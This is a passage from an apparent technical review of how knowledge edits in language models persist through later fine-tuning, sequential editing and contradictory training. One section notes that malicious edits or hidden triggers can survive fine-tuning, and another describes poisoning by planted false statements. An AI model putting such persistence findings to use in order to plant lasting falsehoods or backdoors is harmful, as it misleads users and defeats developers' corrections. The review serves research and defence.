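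Fine-tuning on HotpotQA seems to harm edits more than fine-tuning on commonsense questions. Cheng and colleagues compare the two in six settings, and in five of them edit success was 2 to 14 points lower after HotpotQA. The largest gap was for 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, with 75.6% after HotpotQA and 89.9% after the commonsense data. One of the five is doubtful because it compares a DoRA run on HotpotQA, at 72.8%, with a commonsense score of 76.3% that the main results list for LoRA. The main results list 72.0% for DoRA, which would make success slightly higher after HotpotQA.

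The researchers suggest that data rich in facts may disturb edits more. HotpotQA might also mention some of the edited subjects, in which case part of the loss would come from the data contradicting the edits. A neutral control would have to remove questions that mention those subjects first.

### Is AlphaEdit's null space unprotected?

AlphaEdit changes weights only in directions that hardly affect the model's existing knowledge. Cheng and colleagues propose that this makes its edits fragile, because these directions don't affect the fine-tuning loss and fine-tuning can therefore overwrite the edits without raising it. They did not test this directly, and the mathematics of training gives some reason to doubt it.

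In plain gradient descent, one token with input key $k_i$ changes a weight matrix by $-\eta\,\delta_i k_i^\top$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta_i$ is the error signal at the matrix's output. If $k_*$ is the key of an edited fact, AlphaEdit's change acts on the part of this key that lies in the null space, $Pk_*$. To a first approximation, fine-tuning changes the output for that part by

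$$-\eta \sum_i \delta_i\,(k_i^\top P k_*)$$

If the fine-tuning keys have no component in the null space, every term in the sum is zero and this part of the edit doesn't change. Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the loss carries no penalty, but there is also no gradient to move them that way, so the proposed explanation is incomplete.

The fine-tuning data could push the update into the directions AlphaEdit uses for its edits. AlphaEdit calculates its null space from Wikipedia text, and multiple-choice questions may produce keys that extend into directions Wikipedia text doesn't use. LoRA could also do this whatever the data, because one of its two thin matrices starts with random numbers and can carry the update into directions the training keys never use. Alternatively, the edited matrix could stay intact while training in earlier layers changes the key that reaches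 it, so that the key no longer retrieves the stored answer properly.

The results only partly support the null-space account. The best evidence for it comes from GPT2-XL, where full fine-tuning preserved MEMIT's edits but not AlphaEdit's. In Llama2, full fine-tuning damaged both methods' edits about equally. In GPT-J, it lowered edit success by only 0.3 points for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, and LoRA lowered it by 14.6 points for either method. The paper describes AlphaEdit's edits as consistently more fragile across models, but with 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL, LoRA reduced MEMIT's success more.

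A direct test would split the weight change $U$ that fine-tuning made in an edited layer into $UP$, the part inside the null space, and $U(I-P)$, the part outside it. Adding each part separately to the edited model would show which one breaks the edits. If adding $UP$ alone caused most of the failures, the null-space explanation would be right for that layer.

### Which edits survive, and what replaces them

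Edits can be stable, erased, emergent or impossible. An edit that changed Edwin of Northumbria's religion from Christianity to Islam was stable. Fine-tuning erased another that had assigned Ramalinaceae, a family of lichens, to "Lecanorales". When an edit is erased, the model sometimes returns to its original answer. For example, one edit changed the country of the television series *Savdhaan India* to Poland, but after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again.

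One emergent edit was meant to change the model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. One impossible edit was meant to teach the model that the singer Gemma Bosini is a soprano, but the model answered "Au-natural" both before and after fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues noticed that stable edits, like emergent ones, tend to have common words as their answers, while erased edits have rarer ones. Their evidence is a small set of examples, and some don't fit the pattern. Fine-tuning erased "Poland" and "Philadelphia", for example, though neither word is rare. The edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue appears among both the stable and the emergent edits, presumably in different models or batches, so what happens to an edit depends on those too. Separating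 these influences would require recording the frequency of every target answer and comparing survival rates within the same model and batch.

They explain emergent edits by suggesting that edits in a batch can compete. One edit may make "English" more likely while another, aimed at "Russian", makes it less likely as a side effect. If fine-tuning weakens the second edit, the first can start to work. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model fall back on common answers, some of which happen to match the target. If so, an unedited model should also give more of the target answers after the same fine-tuning. In GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning lowered the unedited model's zsRE score but raised the MEMIT-edited model's, which suggests that at least some emergent edits depend on changes the editor made. Checking the unedited model's answer for each emergent edit would settle which explanation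 is right.

### Changes inside the model

To see why edits are fragile, Cheng and colleagues compared the activations of edited and fine-tuned models with those of the original, using 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks. Editing changed the activations mainly from the edited layers onwards. Fine-tuning changed them much more and in every layer, in a direction nearly at right angles to the change from editing. Models that were both edited and fine-tuned had activations similar to those of models that were only fine-tuned.

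The researchers conclude that the larger shift overwhelms the smaller one, but a shift at right angles to the edit's shift leaves it in place. Suppose an edit moves an activation by 1 unit and fine-tuning then moves it by 5 units at a right angle. The activation is still 1 unit further in the edit's direction than it was originally, but the cosine similarity between the edit's shift and the total shift is only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.20, which makes the edit look nearly gone. Whether the model still gives the new answer depends on how later layers use the combined activation, which these measurements don't cover.

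The size of the shift in activations also depends on the prompts. In a plot that places similar GPT-J activations close together, fine-tuned models separated clearly from other models on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks, but the two groups were mixed together on prompts about edited facts. Much of the large average shift may therefore come from prompts unrelated to the edits.

In a comparison of 20 edits that survived fine-tuning and 20 that were erased, editing had moved the activations further for the edits that survived. A small change in activations may therefore be an early sign of a fragile edit. The paper also reports that the direction of the change differed between the two groups, but its text and figure caption are inconsistent about which group's changes were more similar to those caused by fine-tuning.

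### Edited facts compared with pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can also disturb facts from pretraining, so a loss of edits doesn't by itself show that edits are unusually fragile. A separate experiment on GPT2-XL and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model therefore compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model already knew. The researchers tested fine-tuning on web text, short factual statements, film-review classification and instruction data. They removed every text that shared a content word with the prompts or true answers, so contradictory training data is unlikely to have caused any loss.

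Facts were inserted into Llama 3 with ROME, with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, or with MALMEN, a successor to MEND that handles many edits together. The model was then fine-tuned on up to 100,000 instruction examples.

| Editing method | Edited facts retained (%) | Pretrained facts retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN | 81.5 | 81.7 |

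Judged by how much was lost during later fine-tuning, even MALMEN's edits were more fragile than pretrained knowledge, although the two columns make them look equally durable. Editing had already cut the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and the later fine-tuning changed them very little. The edited facts were at 100% just after editing, so their whole loss came from the later fine-tuning.

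How well edits survived also depended on the kind of fine-tuning data. In GPT2-XL, training on web text did the most damage to ROME's edits, while training on short factual statements did the most damage to those made by MALMEN and one-layer fine-tuning. No method's edits lasted through every task, so a durability test that uses only one dataset can easily favour the wrong method.

Pretrained answers survived fine-tuning better than edited ones, even though edited answers started with a higher average probability (above 99%, compared with about 60%). One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" was 0.992 after editing, but fell to 0.297 after 0.4 passes through the fine-tuning data and 0.049 after 1.2 passes. By then the top answer was "Intel", at 0.170, and "Microsoft" was not among the top three. CounterFact's test would still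 count this edit as a success because "Apple" remained more likely than "Microsoft".

Fine-tuning erases edited facts more easily than facts learned in pretraining, probably because pretraining presents a fact in many wordings and spreads it over many layers, while editing methods typically use one wording and change a few layers. Adding paraphrases of the new fact during editing improved retention, which supports the wording part of this explanation.

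### Freezing the edited layers

If an edit sits in a few layers, excluding those layers from later training should protect it. In the experiment with pretrained facts, edits did last better when the researchers froze the edited layer, and better still when they trained only layers further away from it.

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite in their AlphaEdit experiment, where training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all layers. They reason that when fewer layers learn a task, each must change more, which disrupts edits that depend on several layers working together.

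Much of this disagreement may come from the labelling problem already described. The scores for training all layers match GPT2-XL's, and the main results for Llama2 are much lower:

| Layers fine-tuned | Success, 100 edits (%) | Success, 1,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All, according to the layer experiment | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| All, Llama2 with LoRA in the main results | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| All, Llama2 with DoRA in the main results | 61.0 | 56.9 |
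| Only the edited layers | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Only the other layers | 72.0 | 60.3 |

If the last two rows come from Llama2, freezing the edited layers kept more edits than training the whole model, and the two experiments agree. If all of the layer experiment used GPT2-XL, they disagree. The success rate just after 1,000 edits is 100%, which matches GPT2-XL and not Llama2's 99.1%. However, the fully fine-tuned model answered about 81% of the commonsense questions correctly, which is plausible for Llama2 but would be surprising for a model as small as GPT2-XL. The table may mix results from both models.

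Even with correct labels, the experiments differ in ways that could change the answer. The experiment that favours freezing mostly tested single edits in one layer, where it is easy to avoid training the edited weights. AlphaEdit spread its facts over several layers, in batches of 100 or 1,000. Stopping rules also matter, because training in the freezing experiment continued until the model reached a set performance, which took longer when fewer layers could change.

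A decisive experiment would apply the same edits to one model, then compare fine-tuning all layers, only the edited ones, only the others, or a random group as large as the edited one. It would make the comparison at equal task performance and again at equal total weight change. If the effect comes from larger updates per layer, training the random group should remove about as many edits as training the edited layers. If location matters, training the edited layers should remove the most edits even when the weight changes are the same size. The second result is not a given, because in GPT-J the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for a fact don't predict where an edit works best.

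### Corrections and malicious edits

A company that corrects facts in a model and then fine-tunes it should expect to lose some of the corrections, and may have to apply them again. Testing each important correction after the last round of training takes little effort compared with editing. If the company can choose the order, fine-tuning before editing avoids this source of loss. Cheng and colleagues suggest protecting earlier edits by penalising changes to activations in the edited layers or by keeping fine-tuning updates out of the directions that edits use, but they tested neither method.

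The same results suggest that fine-tuning is not a reliable way to remove malicious edits from a model. In GPT-J with 1,000 MEMIT edits, 98.7% of the zsRE tests still succeeded after full fine-tuning. An attacker may need only one false fact or hidden trigger to survive, so even a low average retention rate offers limited protection.

Fine-tuning only the edited layers is not a dependable way to remove edits either. According to the paper's abstract, it is enough to remove them effectively, with a modest loss of task performance. But in the 100-edit experiment, 66% of the tests still succeeded afterwards, and commonsense accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 81.7% when all layers were trained. A defender would also have to know which layers the attacker had edited.

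## How retention falls as the model learns further facts

A single value of $R$ describes a model at one moment. If 60% of an insertion remains after 100 steps of later training, the share after 10,000 steps could be 50% or zero. Measuring durability therefore requires a curve of retention against the amount of later training, called the dose. Researchers count the dose in steps, tokens, examples or edits, and their conclusions can depend on the unit they choose.

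### Forgetting during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues measured such curves during pretraining in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They took saved copies of OLMo, an open model, from three points in its training and continued training them on the original data, adding passages about invented subjects to some batches. One passage described a government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. Of the 120 passages, 40 appeared ten times word for word, 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, and 40 appeared only once. Repeats were 100 training steps apart.

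For each passage, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability that the model assigned to the missing endings of 15 test sentences. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required combining several of its statements. The log-probability rose after the model encountered the passage, then fell. The rise took several steps because the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, carries part of each update over into the following ones. Chang and colleagues therefore use the highest value in the 50 steps after an encounter as the level just after insertion.

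They use this peak to define two measures. Effectivity is the increase in log-probability from just before an encounter to the peak that follows it. Retainability is normalised retention, $R$, on the log-probability scale, with the level before the first encounter as the original score and the peak after the last encounter as the inserted score. Effectivity was higher in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 1-billion version, but it didn't improve during pretraining. On this account, a model learns a fact through many small gains, each of which partly fades before the next encounter.

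### The shape of the curve

Average retainability fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of $t$, the number of steps since the peak:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The number $a$ is the decay constant. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its fitted values only make sense in base 10. For the middle of the larger model's three saved copies, $a$ was 0.25 on passages the model had met word for word. Every tenfold increase in later training therefore removed a quarter of the original gain. The fitted line gives an $R$ of about 0.60 after 100 steps and 0.35 after 1,000. If the line continued, $R$ would be 0.10 after 10,000 steps and zero after about 25,000.

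The formula is logarithmic, although Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in training would remove the same fraction of what was left, and $R$ would never reach zero. A power law through the same values at 100 and 1,000 steps would still give an $R$ of 0.16 after 25,000 steps. The researchers trained for only about 1,500 steps after the last encounters, too few for the two curves to separate clearly.

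The difference matters for the researchers' explanation of why language models know little about rarely mentioned facts. If $R$ reaches zero before a fact appears again, the model loses each gain before the next and never learns the fact. This explanation requires a curve that reaches zero. The researchers warn that the true threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies between types of fact.

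*ForgetBench* (2026) extends the forgetting curve to editing. It averages retention over all edits of the same age, where age is the number of edits made since. Its memory half-life is the age at which this average first falls to half its initial level. Half-lives are easy to compare across methods but give little information about later retention. On the logarithmic curve above, $R$ reaches 0.5 after about 250 steps and is still 0.25 after 2,500, whereas exponential decay with the same half-life would reduce it to about 0.001 by then.

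### Repetition, batch size and the unit of dose

Chang and colleagues report that models forget duplicated text faster than paraphrased text. In the larger OLMo, the decay constant was higher for duplicated passages in seven of nine comparisons, for example 0.25 against 0.21 on sentences taken from the passages. One of the other comparisons was a tie, and in the last the constant was higher for paraphrased passages. The smaller model, midway through training, forgot paraphrased passages equally fast or slightly faster. The difference also mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the larger model with smaller batches, so the effect is less general than the paper's abstract suggests.

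A passage that loses its gain faster in relative terms can also have started from a higher peak. Word-for-word repetition raised the log-probability more at first, and both kinds of passage ended the measurement at a similar level. That final level therefore matters as well as $R$ for judging how likely the model is to produce the fact.

The effect of batch size on forgetting depends on whether training is measured in tokens or steps. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated zero point for the same word-for-word passages fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, which makes forgetting look 37 times as fast. But the smaller batch also means 16 times as many weight updates for the same number of tokens. In steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to 11,000, and for the earliest saved copy of the model it rose from about 24,000 to 33,000. The small-batch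 runs also started with a fresh optimiser, which may have affected the result.

The effect of a training step depends on the learning rate. Retention of word-for-word passages decayed more slowly in the last saved copy of the larger model, with a constant of 0.20 instead of 0.25, but its learning rate was less than half as high. When the researchers gave all three copies the same constant learning rate, the last one no longer had an advantage. A durability study that reports only the number of steps therefore leaves out much of what determines how far the weights have moved.

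### Facts that contradict common knowledge

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) examines whether some kinds of facts last longer than others. Its dataset, Outlandish, contains five short passages that contradict common knowledge. In one, mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each passage has a "mundane" counterpart that uses the same keywords in a sensible context, and a version with its words in random order. The researchers wrote roughly 200 variations of each outlandish passage so that the model would not just memorise one wording.

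The researchers added these texts to the fine-tuning of PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, and tested how well it predicted four to six keywords per passage. Accuracy on the outlandish passages dropped quickly once the insertions stopped, then appeared to level off. After 10,000 further steps, the model still predicted some of the keywords, even in a run with only ten presentations. It forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much faster. The abstract gives the lifetime of these memories as tens of thousands of steps, but the experiments ran for 10,000 to 15,000 steps.

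The levelling off could still fit a logarithmic curve. With a decay constant of 0.25, retention falls as much between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so the later decline looks almost flat on a linear time axis. The measure is also coarse, since a single keyword changes a passage's accuracy by 17 to 25 percentage points.

The 10,000 steps involved relatively little data. Sun and colleagues mostly used batches of two examples, so the model saw about 20,000 examples after the insertions ended. In the OLMo experiment, 1,500 steps covered about three million sequences.

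The comparison between kinds of facts rests on five passages, and the mundane versions make different claims from the outlandish ones. For example, the counterpart to a passage about a marketplace on the ocean floor describes a concert at a theatre. The concert passage's opening is closer to ordinary text, which may make its keywords easier to displace. This can't fully explain the difference in retention, because the scrambled versions kept the strange openings and models still forgot them quickly. The evidence that the outlandish passages last is stronger, because they did so in PaLM models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters, in Google's Gemma-2B and with three fine-tuning datasets.

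These passages conflicted with what the model had learned earlier, but none of the later training data was chosen to contradict them. Outlandish is therefore evidence that a false fact can survive unrelated training, but it doesn't show whether the fact would survive a correction.

The researchers did find a way to remove the passages from the model while training was still adding them. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the accumulated weight changes and undid the rest. Keyword accuracy fell to almost zero, while the model still learned its main task. This probably works because the main task causes most of the large changes, while occasional false passages mostly cause smaller ones.

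### Twenty invented facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues studied what happens when later training teaches the model more new facts, rather than mostly ordinary text as in the pretraining experiment. In their main experiment, they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 20 invented facts and merged it into the weights of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, before starting on the next fact. They compared repeated-statement training, which used one sentence per fact in two fixed formats, with varied-example training, which used 24 different texts per fact. These texts included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts.

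One of the invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Five types of question test whether the model can recall such a fact, answer a reworded question about it, apply it, combine it with other knowledge, or contrast it with what would normally be true. For example, one combining question asks whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model must answer that the container would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that only restates that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C.

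Right after training on a single fact, lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and by 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Repetition had taught the model to state the fact but not to use it reliably. Training for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve results on the harder question types.

After the model learned the twentieth fact, the researchers retested it on the first 19 without the contrast questions. Strict accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of facts, it was 2.9% and 36.8%, so the large difference doesn't depend on one set. These accuracies aren't values of $R$, because they don't account for how well the model answered just after learning each fact.

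The researchers also tried distillation, which trains a model to imitate a teacher, here a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt. When the model trained on answers the teacher had written, accuracy on the earlier facts ended at 13%. When it trained on its own answers, with the teacher supplying the probabilities, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on the loss function. Both used the varied prompts, but neither did as well as direct fine-tuning on varied examples.

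### The effect of the later facts

In that experiment, all 20 facts had the same kind of training data. Varied examples might have made the early facts more durable or the later training less destructive. To tell these apart, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one original fact and then ten later ones, choosing the kind of data for each part independently. They repeated this for 24 original facts with three random seeds. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the model learned the later ones.

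| Data for the original fact | Later facts from repeated statements (%) | Later facts from varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples instead of repeated statements for the later facts raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Making the same change for the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1). In this setting, whether an inserted fact survives depends mainly on later training, so whoever inserts it has little control over the outcome.

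This seems to conflict with two other results. Paraphrased passages usually decayed more slowly in the larger OLMo, and adding paraphrases during editing improved retention in the experiments that compared edited with pretrained facts. Some of the difference may come from the measure. Varied examples initially gave higher strict accuracy on the harder questions, so if the final accuracy is about the same, facts taught by repetition may have kept a larger share of a smaller gain. The interval is also consistent with a modest benefit. A small advantage from the original wording might appear when the later data are ordinary text but disappear when ten new facts compete with it.

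### Update size and overlap

The size of the weight changes could be a simpler explanation for the 37.6-point difference in accuracy. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, 24 steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps spread over varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The crossed experiment doesn't rule this out, since large updates for later facts would damage an earlier fact however the model had learned it. Researchers could test this by reducing the learning rate for repeated statements until both kinds of data changed the weights by the same amount. If the difference in accuracy disappeared, variety would matter mainly because it keeps updates small.

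Retention may also fall because successive updates use the same directions in the weights and so interfere with one another. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with O-LoRA, which penalises a new adapter for overlapping with the directions that earlier adapters read from their inputs. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Accuracy on questions about applying or combining the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

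This is weaker evidence against interference than it appears, because the adapters hardly overlapped before the penalty was applied. Each adapter reads from 16 directions in a 2,560-dimensional input space. Two random sets of 16 directions would overlap by 16/2,560, or about 0.006, on average, and the adapters overlapped only slightly more than that. The test also used the kind of training that preserved almost half the answers even without the penalty, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would help after training on repeated statements, where the loss is much larger.

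Sun and colleagues also found little alignment, with a cosine similarity of only 0.003 between the weight changes from their outlandish passages and those from ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the passages lasted because the two sets of changes hardly interfered. But O'Neill and colleagues saw substantial forgetting between adapters that were also barely aligned. Vectors with many components are usually close to right angles by chance, so low overlap between weight changes is a poor predictor of whether a fact will survive.

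### Facts that fail every question

The 54 complete failures mentioned earlier come from the runs with repeated statements. They still kept a median of 69% of their gain in log-probability. In the runs with varied examples, only three pairs of a fact and a random seed failed every question.

The model gave 327 wrong answers on the failed facts, and 225 of them contained content from a fact it had learned later. In the main text, the researchers say the model answered with the newest fact, but the count in their appendix includes any later fact. The pattern suggests that later facts interfered with answers about earlier ones, since general confusion alone would not explain it.

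The 69% may still overstate how much of each fact is left. After training on 19 other sentences in the same two formats, a model might assign a higher probability to any short statement of an invented fact, including one it had never seen. Using the original model's log-probability as the floor doesn't correct for this. A better floor would be the trained model's log-probability for comparable facts left out of the training. Subtracting the average rise for those facts would isolate the gain specific to each trained fact.

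The model's general abilities also suffered some damage, even with varied examples. After 20 facts, accuracy on a mixed set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. Damaged reasoning can't account for all the failures, though, because the model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions about applying and combining the learned facts when the researchers put those facts back into the prompt. This result doesn't show whether the missing answers can be recovered from the weights.

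### Thousands of edits

Editing methods are meant to handle many more than twenty facts in sequence. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one at a time, and then tested a group of the earliest edits separately. Their method, HiEdit, chooses which layers to change for each fact. It builds on RLEdit, which is related to MEND and trains its editing networks on whole sequences of edits. The table shows results on zsRE, where each score is the average of efficacy and the paraphrase score.

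| Method | All 8,000 edits (%) | Earliest edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.4 | 9.1 |
| RLEdit | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| HiEdit | 81.0 | 75.2 |

The earliest edits score almost 10 points below the whole set for RLEdit and almost 6 points below it for HiEdit. The two methods score about the same in the first column, so an overall score would hide most of the difference in durability. MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave the model worse at these questions than it was before any editing, so they have lost some of the model's original ability as well as the edits. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues followed the first 500 edits over a longer sequence and found that scores for the competing methods dropped markedly after about 5,000 edits.

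CounterFact's usual scoring rule overstates how well edits last. After 8,000 edits by ordinary fine-tuning, 62.8% of the tests on the earliest edits still succeeded under that rule, but only 0.03% did when Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's first choice. For HiEdit, the figures were 58.2% under the usual rule and 23.1% under the stricter one.

Part of the loss comes from a general breakdown of the model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, made up to 20,877 single edits and found that MEMIT's performance collapsed after about 400 edits and AlphaEdit's after about 4,000. The edited weight matrices grew rapidly before the collapse. For a simplified version of ROME's update, in which $C$ is the identity matrix, the growth from one edit is

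$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the vector the matrix produces for the edited fact before the change, and $v_{\text{new}}$ is the editor's target for that vector after the change. If the new vector is longer than the old one, the matrix grows. In the experiments, larger matrices also led to longer new vectors, so the growth compounded and was roughly exponential.

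Liu and colleagues interrupted this cycle by rescaling every new vector to the typical length in an unedited model. MEMIT then lasted about 1,500 edits, and AlphaEdit reached the end of the sequence without collapsing. Because they changed only the length of the vectors, the result is good evidence that growing weights cause much of the breakdown. The main scores combine edits of all ages, so they don't show whether the oldest edits survive as well as the newest.

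Comparing old and new edits also helps distinguish forgotten edits from ones that never worked. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in a model that processes images and text.

The researchers compared scores for the first and last quarters of a sequence of edits. With methods that changed the model's weights directly, recent edits scored considerably higher than early ones, a sign of forgetting. With WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights, both groups scored about equally low, so forgetting wasn't the main problem.

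A short sequence of edits can fail to show the decline. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on the first of five edited facts fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% by the end, and the researchers concluded that editing is robust. Five edits are too few to support that conclusion for a model that will receive thousands. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model to reason with new facts, and also reports only a modest decline in earlier edits over five successive batches.

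*EngramEdit* (2026) reports the longest sequence of edits among these more favourable results. Its method writes facts into a conditional memory instead of the weights that other editors change. Efficacy stayed high through 5,000 edits on both CounterFact and zsRE. Each test covered all the edits made so far, so widespread forgetting would have lowered the score, but a loss confined to the oldest edits would be harder to see. If the first 500 of 5,000 edits had failed and the rest had worked, the score would still be 90%.

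## Resistance to training on a conflicting answer

In the experiments so far, later training taught the model something else, and any loss of an inserted association was a side effect. Later training can also contradict the association directly. Suppose an editor has inserted (Space Needle, city) → Paris, and the model then trains on texts that place the Space Needle in London. These texts teach a conflicting association, which has the same subject and relation but a different answer. Further training or editing on a conflicting association is called a conflict attack.

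A model can be trained on a conflicting answer through sabotage, a legitimate update or an accident. Someone may plant false statements in its training data, a practice known as poisoning. A developer may need to replace the name of a company's chief executive because the old one has resigned. A model that has learned the new executive's name may then be trained on old news articles by accident. In every case, resistance is measured by how much contradictory training it takes to displace the inserted answer. High resistance protects a model against planted falsehoods and outdated articles, but it also makes it harder for a developer to correct the model again.

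### A fair test

If the score for "Paris" drops after training on London, the contradiction may have caused only part of the drop, because unrelated training weakens inserted facts too. A fair test therefore needs several runs:

1. Insert Paris, and record its score in the original model and just after the insertion.
2. Train copies of the edited model on increasing numbers of examples that place the Space Needle in London.
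3. Train other copies on the same numbers of examples about something else. This is the neutral control.
4. Train copies of the original model, which never received Paris, on the London examples.

Comparing the conflict run with the neutral control gives the conflict-specific loss at a dose $d$:

$$L(d) = R_{\text{neutral}}(d) - R_{\text{conflict}}(d)$$

$R$ is again normalised retention. The crossover dose is the smallest dose at which the rival answer, London, becomes more likely than the inserted answer, Paris. The table shows an invented example in which the log-probability of "Paris" is −9 in the original model and −1 just after the insertion, so $R$ is $(S_{\text{later}} + 9)/8$.

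| Examples | "Paris", neutral control | "Paris", conflict run | "London", conflict run | R, neutral | R, conflict | Conflict-specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −7.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −4.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 20 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −2.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 40 | −2.2 | −4.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 80 | −2.6 | −6.6 | −0.3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

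After 80 examples, "Paris" has lost 70% of its gain. The neutral control lost 20% after the same number of examples, so the contradiction accounts for the other 50 percentage points. London overtakes Paris between 20 and 40 examples, at about 21 if we draw a straight line between those two measurements. The model then prefers London even though $R$ is still close to 0.8, meaning that most of the log-probability gain for Paris remains. A study that reports only one of these two measures can therefore be misleading.

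The original model provides a baseline for judging whether 21 examples is few or many. Suppose London rises just as fast there, but takes 60 examples to overtake Seattle, the answer from pretraining. Then the insertion did not slow the learning of London, and London overtook Paris after about a third as many examples as it needed to overtake Seattle. If London had risen slowly in both models, the more likely reason would be that London is a hard answer to teach for this prompt.

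The choice of conflicting answer also matters. Training on Seattle would bring back an answer the model already knew, and would probably take less training than London. Seattle is the right choice for testing accidental contradiction, because most ordinary text about the Space Needle places it there. A new answer such as London is closer to what someone poisoning the training data, or a developer updating a fact, would teach.

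When a study tests many facts, some will not cross over even at the largest dose. Leaving them out would make the insertion look weaker than it is, so the study should record their crossover dose as "more than 80" and report the median, or the share of facts that have crossed over at each dose. It should also report how often the rival becomes the model's first choice, because London can be more probable than Paris while a third answer is more probable than both.

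The neutral control's examples should match the London examples in length and format and mention neither the Space Needle nor the cities involved. Even then, equal numbers of training steps can change the weights by different amounts, as O'Neill and colleagues caution about their own comparison. Contradictory examples are likely to change them more. For one answer token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is $p - y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the desired answer and 0 elsewhere. If the model is almost certain of Paris and the example gives London, this vector has one entry near 1 and another near −1, so its length is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. If the example concerns an unknown subject and the model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, the length is about 1. A study should therefore report how far the weights moved in each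 run, and ideally add a second control trained until its weights have moved as far as those in the conflict run.

This test combines controls from several studies and is not an established standard. Cheng and colleagues compare edited models with unedited copies after the same fine-tuning. Other studies include contradictory edits, comparisons with non-contradictory training, or dose curves, but each leaves out at least one of the runs in this test.

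### ConflictEdit and the Conflict Score

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConflictEdit, an early benchmark for contradictory edits. It consists of pairs of edits built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a coverage pair, both edits change the object for the same subject and relation, first from $o_1$ to $o_2$ and then from $o_2$ to $o_3$. Only this type of pair fits the definition of a conflict attack given above.

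The other types contradict the first edit indirectly. In a reverse pair, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. In a composite pair, a third fact links the edits and should stay the same. For example, one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the next changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The third fact is that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, so the model should now answer that *Hamlet* was written in German.

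The Conflict Score checks whether the later answer has won:

$$\text{CS} = \mathbb{1}\{\,p_{\theta'}(k_n) > p_{\theta'}(k_o)\,\}$$

Here $k_o$ is the fact from the first edit, $k_n$ is the fact that should replace it, and $\theta'$ is the model's weights after both edits. The expression is 1 if the model assigns a higher probability to the new fact and 0 if it doesn't, and the reported score is the percentage of cases where it is 1. A high score is good if the goal is for updates to take effect, but it means the first edit resisted poorly. With a Conflict Score of 96%, the first fact remained at least as likely as the new one in only 4% of cases.

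A second measure, Conflict Magnitude, is the share of the old fact's probability that the second edit removes:

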